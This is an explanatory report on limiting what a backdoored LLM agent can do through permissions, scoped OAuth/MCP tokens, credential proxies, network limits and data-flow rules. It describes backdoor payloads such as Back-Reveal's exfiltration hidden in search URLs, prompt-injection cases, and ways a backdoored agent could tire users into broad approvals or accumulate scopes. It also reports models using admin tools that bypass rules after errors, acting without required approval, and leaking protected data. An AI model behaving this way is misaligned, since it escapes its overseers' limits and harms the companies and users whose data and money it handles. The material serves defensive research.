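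Michael and Roesner find three common aims in the research: little work for the user, policies with a formal basis, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. No proposal achieves all three, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it.

The researchers also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. These products did better at letting users change their minds, but they tended either to ask users constantly or to give them very little control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, with no way to approve in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote machine, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

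Some settings also did less than they appeared to. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created a draft without asking, and the log marked the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to permanently revoke access to a folder, because users could reopen old sessions that still had the permission. A company that counts on approval to contain a backdoor should therefore test what each setting blocks. These products change often, and the researchers could only observe them from outside.

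### Narrowing permissions task by task

The accounts agent doesn't need `pay_invoice` on a day when it only has to email last week's totals. Removing the permissions each task doesn't need reduces what a backdoor can do if its trigger appears that day. Three systems do this at different levels of detail.

AgenTRIM works on whole tools. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), it restricts which tools the agent is offered at each step. To contain a backdoored model, the harness must also refuse calls to withheld tools.

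MiniScope works on the scopes that services already offer. It orders them by containment (permission to manage a mailbox includes permission to read it) and then searches for the smallest set that covers the task. The search uses an integer program, a method for optimizing over yes-or-no choices. In its simplest form, a program of this kind sets *x*ₛ to 1 if it grants scope *s* and to 0 if it doesn't, and solves:

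minimize Σₛ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ, such that every action in the task has at least one granted scope that permits it.

Here *c*ₛ is a cost that reflects how much power the scope gives. The choice of costs matters because there may be no single smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether their optimum is unique. Suppose the weekly totals are in both the mailbox and a shared folder. The agent could do its job with permission to read all the mail or all the files, and neither permission includes the other. The costs then determine which permission the agent gets, so whoever sets them is partly writing the policy, as is whoever lists the actions in the task. If that list comes from the agent's own plan, a backdoored agent can add actions the task does not need.

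PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues built, is the most precise of the three because it also covers arguments. It works as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and the text goes to each connected service.
2. A language model at each service translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Nobody ever runs this program.
3. Ordinary code extracts the call that this particular service should expect, with a formula for each argument and any conditions that must hold first.
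4. Each service signs the results it returns, so that other services can verify where a number came from.
5. When a call arrives, the service computes what the arguments should be. It runs the call if they match and otherwise asks the user.

Suppose the task is to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. Citi returns a signed balance of $1,200. Chase then accepts a $300 payment to Citi, but it asks the user about a $301 payment to Citi or a $300 payment to anyone else.

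Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 harmful calls, which changed values, swapped tools or skipped conditions. PAuth let every legitimate task run and stopped every harmful call to ask the user. Their threat model allows for a malicious agent, which makes PAuth unusually relevant to backdoors, but the harmful calls were simulated, not made by a backdoored model.

PAuth works only on services that have installed it, and an attacker has no reason to install it on their own server. PAuth could therefore protect the bank, but the harness would still have to block an upload like SilentCall's.

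The second gap concerns values that appear only in free text. If the task is to send a report to the third address in a contacts file, the mail service can't work out the address in advance, so it asks the user. To avoid that prompt, the agent may rewrite the task with the address filled in and highlighted, and the user signs the new version. A backdoored agent could fill in the wrong address, and the report would go there unless the user noticed. Much of the accounts agent's work is like this, because the amounts it pays come from suppliers' invoices.

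Any method of narrowing permissions can leave an agent with too few to finish its task, or with so many that it may still be able to carry out a backdoor's payload. Parkinson and colleagues mention a reported attack in which text in a public GitHub repository steered an agent into publishing its user's private repositories. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this, but it would be too narrow for a next task such as fixing a failing build, which requires write permission.

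Companies are likely to notice permissions that are too narrow much sooner than permissions that are too broad. Narrow permissions make a task fail and bring a complaint the same day, while broad ones cause no trouble until something misuses them. If administrators adjust permissions mainly in response to complaints, the permissions will keep growing. Parkinson and colleagues cite figures from ordinary computing that fit this pattern. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

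### When agents choose stronger tools than they need

If several permitted tools can do a job, the agent decides which one to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models choose the weakest tool that is good enough. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and education. Each scenario offers six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. Two judge models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone, so the agent never needed a broad one.

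Each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the model called it, and worked after that. The model had up to five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a failure if the model used a broad tool before trying every narrow one.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool straight away in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. In one case, a smaller Qwen model tried to enroll a student in a course, got an error saying the service was briefly unavailable, and switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrollment rules.

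These models were not backdoored and no attacker was involved, so an attempt to use an unnecessarily powerful tool is weak evidence of a backdoor. A payload that calls an administrator's tool just after an error could look like this ordinary overreach.

Yang and colleagues told the models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before moving to a stronger one. This lowered the failure rate, but the effect weakened once the narrow tools had returned errors. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably help either. One method reduced a Qwen2.5 model's score for harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

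Training models specifically to choose narrow tools worked better. The researchers first trained models on examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with narrow tools and penalized choosing broad ones too early. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the best of the three trained models reached 18.9%. The models' scores on general tests changed little.

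Such training reduces the damage from mistakes in a model without a backdoor. It gives no assurance against a backdoor, because a model could choose the weakest tool in all 544 scenarios and still choose the strongest when the trigger appears. A dishonest publisher could add this training to make the model look safer. The company might weaken the backdoor by retraining the downloaded model, but it can't confirm that without knowing the trigger. Removing the strong tool from the allowlist prevents its use whichever tool the model would choose.

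### Reusing an approval without widening it

Users also set permissions when they answer approval prompts. A typical prompt offers "Allow once", which means answering again for the next file, or "Always allow", which permits every later use of the tool with any arguments. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, described in *Options, Not Clicks*, to provide an intermediate option.

ConLeash runs between the agent and its tools, and describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does to it (such as read, write or delete). An approval covers a range of values for each property. If *φ* describes a new call and *φ*′ describes an earlier approval, the call can run without a prompt when

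*φ* ⊑ *φ*′,

meaning that every property of the call falls within the approved range. Suppose the accounts agent asks to read one invoice. The user can approve that file, its folder or a wider area. After the user chooses the folder, ConLeash lets the agent read other invoices there, but it asks again before the agent deletes one or opens the payroll folder. If the closest matching rules disagree, it also asks. Users can add prohibitions in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside this folder", and these override every approval.

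Ordinary code makes the comparison, but a language model assigns the four properties, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its errors can keep ConLeash from asking the user when it should. In 984 test sequences, many of them partly synthetic, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of the calls that exceeded an approval or broke a rule. When the researchers replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved, while "Always allow" detected none.

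Of the 16 people in the user study, 13 said in a screening questionnaire that they used "Always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the ordinary buttons, in varying order. With ConLeash, they chose a lasting but limited approval in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% for the unlimited "Always allow" in the ordinary interface. ConLeash handled 41.9% of tool calls under approvals that participants had already given. In three further tasks, participants wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45. The other three were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

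The study is small, and its participants came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn. It shows that people will use limited approvals when a prompt offers them, but not that they choose safe limits or refuse a dangerous call when the next prompt appears.

Li and colleagues designed ConLeash for agents that overstep by accident, and they assume that the agent software is generally not malicious. A backdoored agent could steer the user's approvals by choosing what to request and in what order. For example, it could request several harmless files from different folders until the user, tired of answering, approves access to the whole disk. That approval would also let a payload read the bank credentials. A prohibition that the user or administrator wrote before the agent started would still apply, because later approvals can't override it.

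## What do scoped credentials and network limits add?

Allowlists, argument checks and saved approvals all work inside the harness, so they cover only what passes through it. Suppose the company has left `run_shell` on the accounts agent's allowlist, and the payment service's key is in a settings file that shell commands can read. When the trigger appears, the agent can run a command that contacts the payment service directly. Because the agent makes no `pay_invoice` call, the harness doesn't compare the account number with the company's records, and the payment service receives a valid key and sends the money.

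Surapani and colleagues call an ordinary API key a bearer secret. Anyone who has it can use it, and the service can't distinguish the intended agent from compromised software. But the service can limit what the key can be used for. For example, a payment service can refuse transfers to accounts that the company hasn't registered, whether the request comes through `pay_invoice`, a shell command or the attacker's own computer.

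Surapani and colleagues compare six places to check an agent's actions, from a guard beside the model to the service that carries out the request. A check near the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one at the service, which often has only the credential holder's identity to go on. The company needs both, because the payment service has no record of which invoices arrived this morning and the harness can't stop a request that doesn't pass through it.

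### What a credential can limit

A scoped credential is usually a token, a string that the harness attaches to each request. The table shows five limits the company might want on its payment token and how OAuth handles each.

| Limit | Example | In OAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted operations | Create payments, but don't add payees | Scopes |
| Named resources | Only the account that pays suppliers | Often missing from ordinary scopes |
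| Intended recipient | Only the payment service may accept the token | A `resource` or `audience` value in the token request |
| Expiry | 15 minutes | A lifetime in seconds |
| Revocation | The company can cancel the token early | Depends on the service |

A token's intended recipient is the service allowed to accept it. Without this limit, a malicious tool server could collect the tokens that agents send it and try to use them at other services.

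A short expiry mainly protects against token theft. If a payload sends a token to the attacker, the attacker has only a few minutes to use it. Expiry helps much less against a payload that acts at once, since a triggered agent can make a payment within seconds of receiving a fresh token. Surapani and colleagues discuss a stricter approach, just-in-time provisioning, in which the system grants authority only when a specific action needs it and passes the checks. The accounts agent would then have no payment permission while it was reading email.

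A token can also outlast its task. If the agent finishes paying invoices in two minutes, a 15-minute token stays valid for another 13. Surapani and colleagues list task completion, a change of model and abnormal patterns of calls among the events that should cancel a credential. A company worried about backdoors could sensibly add a refused `run_shell` call to that list.

### How an agent gets its token

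Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting them. The current rules for permissions, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), build on OAuth and apply to tool servers that an agent reaches over the web. They work roughly like this:

1. The harness contacts the tool server without a token. The server refuses and should list the scopes that the request requires.
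2. The harness looks up which authorization server issues tokens for that tool server.
3. It opens a browser page where the user can approve the scopes. The request has to name the tool server that will receive the token.
4. The authorization server issues the token, and the harness attaches it to every later request.
5. The tool server must confirm that the token is meant for it and is still valid. If the scopes don't cover the operation, it refuses and should list the missing ones.

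Two of the defaults favor convenience over narrow permissions. One applies when the tool server doesn't list any scopes in its first refusal, in which case the harness requests every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a general-purpose client usually can't judge which scopes it needs, so the authorization server and the user decide. The same guide warns server developers against advertising every possible scope, because this fallback would then produce a very broad token.

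The second default applies when an agent needs more permission partway through a task. The harness should request a new token covering everything it requested before plus whatever is missing:

*S*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *S*ₒₗ𝒹 ∪ *S*ₘᵢₛₛᵢₙ𝓰

Permissions therefore accumulate. If the user lets the accounts agent add one new supplier as a payee, each later token can include permission to add payees, long after that supplier has been added. A backdoored agent could exploit this by attempting operations it isn't allowed to perform, since each refusal can send the user another permission request. The user still has to approve, but a permission granted once for a good reason can remain for a payload to use later.

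The company can configure its harness more strictly. The specification recommends this "step-up" procedure for software that acts for a user, but it also allows other responses to a refusal. Software that acts on its own behalf may abandon the request. If the agent's model is suspect, it would be safer to issue a separate token for the exceptional operation and discard it afterwards.

### Where scopes are too coarse

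Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `email.send` permits sending mail but doesn't specify the recipient. The harness can use an argument rule to restrict `send_email` to the auditor's address, but a shell command that uses the same token could still email anyone. A `files.read` scope doesn't specify which documents the task requires, how many times the agent may read them, or that permission ends when the task does.

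Services can offer narrower permissions if their developers build them. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token request carry details of a particular transaction, such as the payee and the amount. Macaroons, another kind of token, can carry added restrictions on the recipient, the time or the number of uses. Both work only if the receiving service understands and enforces the restrictions. The MCP specification also lets a server choose the required scopes based on a request's arguments, so a payment service could require an extra scope for transfers above 5,000.

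If the service offers none of this, the company can limit the account instead of the token. It could give the accounts agent its own mailbox, with a gateway that delivers outgoing mail only to the auditor's address. It could also open a separate bank account for supplier payments and keep only enough in it for a week. Neither measure requires a new kind of token, and both still apply if the agent gets around the harness.

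A tool that accepts a narrow token can also hold a broader credential of its own. The MCP specification does not determine how a server proves its identity to another service when it passes on a request. According to Stack Overflow's *is that allowed authentication and authorization in model context protocol* (2026), it could use a password, an API key or an OAuth token. A payment tool might accept a limited token from the accounts agent and then contact the bank with a key that can move any amount. Only the tool's own code would then enforce the limits, and a mistake there would expose the whole account. The company has to examine the tool's credential as carefully as the agent's.

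### The confused deputy

When several agents work together, one agent may be able to use another's permissions. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority gets a privileged program to use its authority on their behalf.

Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks a coordinating agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The coordinating agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without explaining that the task was read-only, and the sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can confirm which agent contacted it, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

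If today's date triggers a backdoor in the coordinating agent, that agent can ask for the payment without any such email, and the finance sub-agent may comply even if its own model is sound. Removing `pay_invoice` from the coordinating agent would not help. The sub-agent's permissions have to come from the task the user delegated, not from the coordinating agent's description of it, which isn't good evidence of what the user wanted.

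Tool servers can also become confused deputies. Some connect many client agents to an outside service under a single identity, and the service may store a user's approval of that identity. A malicious new client could then use the old approval without the user seeing a new request. Model Context Protocol therefore requires these servers to obtain and record consent separately for each client. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also prohibits a tool server from forwarding the token it received to the service behind it. The server must use a separate token for that service, which keeps the limits and logs of the two connections separate.

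### Passing on less authority

OAuth has a procedure for giving a sub-agent less authority than the agent delegating to it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how a program can present one token to an authorization server and receive another for a different service. The new token can have fewer scopes and expire sooner. In the paper's example, a service trades a token it has received for one that works at a single backend service for one minute.

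Suppose the accounts agent has a sub-agent read invoices. The harness could exchange the main token for one that has the scope `read`, is intended for the file service and expires after ten minutes. If the sub-agent's model has a backdoor, it still can't use this token at the payment service.

Careless requests can produce more authority than anyone intended. A token request can list several scopes and several services, and the resulting token carries every scope at every service. Jones and colleagues describe this as a Cartesian product:

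rights = scopes × services

A sub-agent that has to read files and create payments might request the scopes `read` and `write` for both the file service and the payment service. This request covers four rights, including permission to change files, although the sub-agent needs only two. Using a separate exchange for each service would avoid this.

The exchange also leaves the original token valid, unless that token has a special restriction such as single use. A backdoored agent that receives a narrow token but keeps the broad one still has all its original access, so the harness should perform the exchange and give the agent only the narrow token. Cancelling the original token may not cancel the tokens derived from it, because the standard leaves this to each implementation. A company that discovers a backdoor may have to cancel each derived token separately or wait for it to expire, which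 is another reason to keep token lifetimes short.

Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways for one party to act for another. In impersonation, the service treats the agent as if it were the user. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both the user and the agent. Delegation is more useful for containment because the payment service can set a lower limit for the accounts agent than for the accountant it works for, and can log which of them made a payment.

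Reviewing each agent's permissions separately can miss dangerous combinations. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes mapping which agents can influence one another. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel then scores how far apart the resources involved are within the company:

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

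Here *D* is the depth, within the company's structure, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive they are. Two resources in the same department (*D* = 1) score between 1/8 and 1/4, while two that share only the company as a whole (*D* = 0) score between 1/2 and 1.

Suppose an inbox agent saves invoices to a folder, and a payments agent reads that folder and has access to another department's payroll records. The score for the link between them is the widest gap between what the first can write and what the second can read, so the payroll permission raises it to at least 1/2. The company sets a threshold and reviews any link whose score reaches it. A high score shows that the combination of permissions is risky, but not that one agent has ever controlled the other.

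In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) propose also dividing the work over time. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile, and a new agent handles each task with only the data it needs. The system discards that agent when the task ends. This removes any injected instructions the agent picked up, but not a backdoor, because the next agent runs on the same weights and reads the same date. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's agent is benign. Their design would still reduce what each triggered agent could steal if something other than the suspect model decides which data to release.

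### Keeping the key away from the agent

The agent doesn't need to possess a credential to use it. The company can store the payment key in a proxy, a separate program that relays requests between the agent and the payment service. A payment then goes as follows:

1. The agent's software sends a payment request to the proxy without the bank's key.
2. The proxy checks the operation, the account and the amount.
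3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the key and forwards it to the payment service.
4. The proxy removes any credentials from the response before returning it.

A payload can't upload the key because the key never enters the agent's environment. The agent can still use the key through the proxy, so the check in step 2 is essential. Without it, the proxy would add the key to every request, and a triggered agent could pay anyone. Like the harness, the proxy has to run where the agent's tools can't reach it.

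The agent's software needs a credential to identify itself to the proxy, and that credential could leak too, so the bank should not accept it. Surapani and colleagues recommend separating the credential that identifies a running program from the authority to act, which the system grants only after evaluating the request.

MCP servers can fill the role of the proxy when they run on another machine and hold their own credentials for the service behind them. Local servers are riskier. Under MCP, a server that communicates directly with the agent on the same computer should take its credentials from its environment (the settings a program receives when it starts) rather than follow MCP's optional authorization rules. If the agent's shell runs under the same account as the server, a command may be able to read those settings. Anyone using local servers with an untrusted model should isolate them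 from the shell.

### Limiting where data can go

A credential restricts what the agent can do only at the services that check it. SilentCall's payload sent credentials to a storage location that the attacker would control, where nobody would check the company's permissions. To block that upload, the company has to limit the network connections the agent's software can make.

An outbound allowlist blocks traffic to any destination not on the list. The company enforces it outside the agent's environment, in a firewall or an egress proxy that all outgoing traffic must pass through, so it covers any program the agent starts, including a Python script or test file whose contents the harness never inspected. The accounts agent could be limited to one destination, the proxy that holds its keys. A software-engineering agent is harder to restrict because it may need to download packages from many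 places.

The limits must also cover name resolution, the lookup that turns a server's name into a network address. Model Context Protocol recommends applying the same checks to redirects, in which a permitted server sends the program to another address, and blocking requests to private addresses inside the company's network. Some cloud computers can obtain credentials from a special internal address, so an agent that can reach it might acquire powerful credentials that nobody meant to give it. These recommendations concern malicious tool servers that misdirect an agent's software, but the same addresses are dangerous when a backdoored model chooses them.

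A destination rule can't distinguish a good request from a bad one to the same server, so a payload may be able to send data out through a permitted service. A proxy that can read the requests can be more selective. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies rules to a browser agent's web requests rather than its clicks. Whatever the agent clicks, buying something requires a recognizable request to the shop's server. The system relies on the website's developers to describe what the requests mean.

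### One payload with two sets of credentials

Suppose the accounts agent's trigger appears and the payload gets around the harness's argument rules by running its own program. In the first setup, the company has given the agent a single key that never expires and opens the whole mailbox, the whole company drive and every bank account. The network is unrestricted.

In the second setup, a proxy holds a separate 15-minute token for each service. The file token gives access only to the invoice folder. The payment service accepts only payments of up to 5,000 from one account to registered suppliers. The mail gateway delivers only to the auditor. The agent's software can connect only to the proxy.

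| What the payload attempts | Broad key, open network | Narrow tokens, restricted network |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the attacker's account | The payment goes through from any company account | The payment service refuses the payee |
| Upload the payroll file | The upload succeeds | The file service refuses to open the file |
| Upload the invoices | The upload succeeds | The agent can read them, but the network blocks the upload |
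| Send the credential to the attacker | The attacker can use it until someone cancels it | The agent has no copy of the service tokens |
| Pay a registered supplier 4,900 that nobody owes | The payment goes through | The payment goes through |

The second setup still permits the last payment because the credential, payee and amount are all valid. It stops the others even though the harness's argument rules have failed. These results depend on each service enforcing its limit. An OAuth token with the scope `payments:create` would not by itself block payments to the attacker's account.

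In the GitHub attack mentioned earlier, the agent could publish private repositories only because its token gave it access to them. Christodorescu and colleagues analyze 11 attacks on real agent products and list excessive privilege among the causes of four, including data theft from Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code and leaked secrets from the coding agent Devin. They also list insecure information flow as a cause of all four, so narrower credentials would have addressed only part of the problem.

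Broad credentials also make it harder to respond to an attack. Model Context Protocol warns that cancelling a key that every job uses stops all of those jobs. Staff may therefore hesitate to cancel it over a single suspicious log entry. Cancelling the accounts agent's payment token would interrupt only the invoice run, so the company could do that first and investigate afterwards.

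## Which attacker goals fit inside permitted actions?

The 4,900 payment that nobody owed went through under both sets of credentials because it broke no rule. An attacker who trains a backdoor can choose a payload like this from the start, so a company needs to know which attacker goals its permissions allow.

Whether an attacker's goal fits inside permitted actions depends on what the attack requires beyond the access the agent already has for its job. It may require a forbidden tool, or a permitted tool with a forbidden argument. It may require a combination of calls, each of which would be permitted on its own. Or it may require only that the agent choose a harmful value from the permitted ones.

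### Eight goals for the accounts agent

The table assumes that the accounts agent has no `run_shell`, can email only the auditor, and can pay only registered suppliers at the account numbers on file.

| Attacker's goal | What the payload needs | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the company's files | A forbidden tool, `run_shell` | The tool allowlist, backed by network limits |
| Email bank details to an outsider | A forbidden recipient | The argument check on `send_email`, or the mail gateway |
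| Pay a false supplier | A forbidden account number | The argument check on `pay_invoice`, or the payment service's list of payees |
| Pay an invoice twice | Two payments that would each pass alone | A record of paid invoice numbers |
| Send raw invoice rows to the auditor | A permitted read, then a permitted email | A data-flow rule, or an email format with no room for the rows |
| Misstate the totals | A wrong number in a permitted email | No permission rule, but ordinary code could recompute the totals |
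| Favor one supplier | A choice of whom to pay first | No permission rule, but a fixed payment order would remove the choice |
| Omit a warning about a suspicious invoice | No call at all | No check on calls, but a separate program could raise the warning |

The rule against false suppliers checks a payment's account number against the company's records, so it wouldn't stop an agent that could edit those records. The agent could change Northgate Paper's account number with one permitted call and pay the new account with the next. Only staff should be able to change the records, through a system that the agent's tools can't reach.

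With better records to check a tool call's arguments against, the harness can also block some harmful choices that would otherwise be permitted. If it requires every payment to match an invoice that a person has approved, and takes the amount from that approval, it will refuse the 4,900 payment that nobody owes.

Sending raw rows to the auditor is harder to prevent. The agent has to read the invoices to add them up, and the auditor is the correct recipient, so both calls are legitimate. But the auditor needs only the totals, and the rows include suppliers' bank details. In an experiment by Dong and colleagues, a planted memo pressed models to include a customer's personal details in a tool call. The results suggest that a privacy instruction won't reliably prevent this kind of disclosure. Across all 120 sessions, including 30 with no privacy restriction, each model disclosed protected details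 in between 20.8% and 75.0% of its sessions. The strictest instruction cut the overall rate from 66.7% to 26.7%. Under it, the two DeepSeek models disclosed no protected details, but the three Claude models disclosed them in 8 of 18 sessions.

None of those models had a known backdoor. A backdoored model could follow the instruction until its trigger appeared, so the harness has to enforce the limit. The company could replace `send_email` with a narrower tool, `send_totals`, which accepts one number per supplier and has no free-text field. The agent could no longer paste in the rows, but it could still enter a wrong number.

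An agent can report a wrong number without breaking any permission rule, as with the false status reports in the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues. An omitted warning is even harder for these rules to prevent, since the harness can only refuse calls that the model makes.

### How often a task's own tools are enough

The table covers one invented job, while *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced the prompt-injection benchmark, covers many. Each of its 629 test cases pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and in 17% of them (about 107) the tools the task required were also sufficient for the attack.

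This count comes from a test of a simple defense, the tool filter. Before the model reads any outside content, it picks the tools it will need, and the harness withholds the rest. The filter lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. It worked well because many of the users' tasks required only reading, such as summarizing email, while the attacker's goal required sending or changing something. It failed when the agent couldn't know in advance which tools it would need, and in the 17% of cases where the tools required for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

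The overlap depends only on the two goals and the available tools, so it applies to backdoors better than the 7.5% does. A backdoored agent that attempts its payload almost every time, as in SilentCall, could succeed in all of the overlapping cases, even if someone else had given it only the tools each task needs. If the backdoored model chose its own tools, as in this defense, it could succeed in even more cases.

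A publisher can choose a payload that suits the model's intended job, so the 17% is not an estimate of how many real backdoors would succeed. For example, a model trained for accounting work could have a payload that needs only payments and email, and the overlap for that payload could be close to 100%.

The count also ignores arguments, so it overstates what would get past a harness that checks, for example, an email's recipient.

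In another respect it may understate the problem, because each case involves a single task. *AgentDojo* points out that if an agent works through several tasks without clearing its context, an injected instruction could tell it to wait for a task that comes with the right tools. A backdoor stays in the weights even when the context is cleared, and its trigger can be the kind of task that brings the permission it needs. The accounts agent might behave correctly whenever it only emails totals, and misbehave only when the company gives it `pay_invoice`.

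The benchmark has also grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so the 17% describes only the original set.

### Permitted calls that add up to a theft

Some data thefts need two permissions that are harmless separately. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) classifies 38 threats to agents that use the Model Context Protocol, all demonstrated in a laboratory or in real use. One is the "parasitic toolchain", in which an attacker links individually harmless tools to steal data. The paper's real-world example is the GitHub attack that exposed private repositories.

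Shen and colleagues also describe "privacy inversion", in which an agent infers a private fact from sources that are harmless on their own. Suppose an agent can read its company's travel bookings and meeting-room calendar. It might work out that the company is negotiating a merger, although this appears in neither source. A rule protecting the merger documents would not apply, because the agent never opened them.

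Zhang and Pei's Back-Reveal attack, which used backdoored agents to steal stored user information, is the clearest example of such a combination. They assumed that a dishonest publisher offers a model specialized for some field, and that users run it with two common tools. One reads what the agent has stored about the user, such as a name, location and contact details. The other sends search requests to outside sources. Once triggered, the agent read the stored data, encoded it and put it in the web address of what looked like a search request. The request went to the attacker's server, which posed as a source of documentation.

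Zhang and Pei tested models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, in versions for livestreamers, people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. With synthetic user data, every version made both calls in over 94% of triggered requests. The models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%.

Three kinds of content filter proved insufficient. Rerankers keep only the most relevant retrieved texts, and NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard screen those texts for hostile instructions. When the attacker's server replied with ordinary, relevant information, 98.8% to 99.9% of its replies got through, depending on the filters. The replies contained nothing hostile, and the user's data had already left in the request.

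The server could also word its replies to make the agent ask the user for more details, which the agent would send out in its next request. Zhang and Pei estimate that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of ten personal details over five turns this way. They calculated this from single-turn success rates and assumed the user answers every question, so they treat it as an upper bound.

They recommend controls on the tool calls themselves:

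- Allow search tools to contact only vetted servers, with quotas on how much each tool may send.
- Audit outgoing calls for long unreadable strings and for values that came from the user's stored data.
- Separate reading memory from writing to the network, so that one run can't do both without explicit permission.

They also recommend checking where a model came from and scanning its tool use for backdoors. They tested none of these measures, so any judgment of them has to be based on how the attack worked.

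The list of vetted servers looks the most promising, because Back-Reveal can't collect anything unless the agent contacts the attacker's server. The list would fail if the company mistook that server for a genuine documentation source and approved it. An audit for unreadable strings should catch the encoded data in these experiments, but it would be much weaker against a few facts written in ordinary words. Separating memory from the network resembles the forbidden combinations Parkinson and colleagues proposed. It doesn't require anyone to recognize the stolen data, but it blocks useful work. For example, an assistant that looks up local care homes has to know where the user lives and search the web.

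### Rules that follow the data

A data-flow rule is a less drastic way to prevent such combinations. It lets the agent read private data and use the network, but blocks any call that would send that data out. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning formalized for ordinary programs in 1976.

In the simplest version, the harness attaches a label to everything the agent reads, such as "public" or "internal". A tool call then inherits the labels of all the inputs that went into it:

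*L*(call) = *L*(*x*₁) ⊔ *L*(*x*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(*x*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the inputs and ⊔ combines their labels, so one internal input makes the whole call internal. Each destination *d* has a clearance *C*(*d*), the most sensitive label it may receive. The call can run only if

*L*(call) ⊑ *C*(*d*),

meaning that the call's label is no more sensitive than the destination's clearance.

Suppose the invoices are labeled internal and the auditor has clearance only for public information and approved totals. The harness blocks an email containing raw rows because the email inherits the internal label. It also blocks an email containing only totals, since the model calculated them from the invoices. The company therefore needs an exception, and the safest is to have ordinary code compute the totals and give them a label that the auditor may receive. If the model could relabel its own output, a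 backdoored model could label the bank details as totals.

Language models make the labels hard to keep precise. A model's output can depend on anything in its context, so a cautious harness gives each call the labels of everything the model has read. After the agent opens one internal file, every email it writes is labeled internal, even if the email uses nothing from that file. *Sightline* (2026) reduces this problem, called label creep, by estimating which inputs influenced a call and dropping the other labels. In a test on AgentDojo, none of 34 attack calls got past a rule that used the remaining labels.

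That result doesn't apply to a backdoor triggered by the date. The test used an integrity rule, which blocked any call with side effects if untrusted content, such as an injected instruction, had influenced it. Today's date comes from the harness's own trusted instructions, so a call it triggers may carry no untrusted label. A confidentiality rule tracks private data and restricts where it can be sent, whatever made the agent send it. A company worried about backdoors therefore needs confidentiality rules even if its integrity rules have stopped every prompt injection.

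### AGATE's results

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built *AGATE*, a gate that compares text instead of passing labels through the model. It works at the harness and uses no language model to make its decisions. It separately checks whether the operator, or an approval that the harness itself recorded, authorizes the action, and whether the data in the call may go to its destination.

For the data check, AGATE records the paths of files the agent reads and stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches of their text. When a call would cross a protected boundary, such as the edge of the company's network, AGATE searches the parts of the call that carry data for the same text or paths. If it finds a match that the operator's policy forbids, it refuses the call, even if the agent has permission to use the tool.

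Zhang and colleagues' paper on AGATE, their proposed defense, opens with an attack that a tool allowlist would miss. Maintenance instructions tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, the public entry that links a website's name to its address. Reading files and updating DNS records are both routine, but the value is the server's password, and whoever controls the domain can read it. In tests without AGATE, agents on two different harnesses copied a harmless stand-in value into the DNS update. The paper describes how AGATE could match the copied value, but only as a walkthrough of the design, without measuring a blocked attempt.

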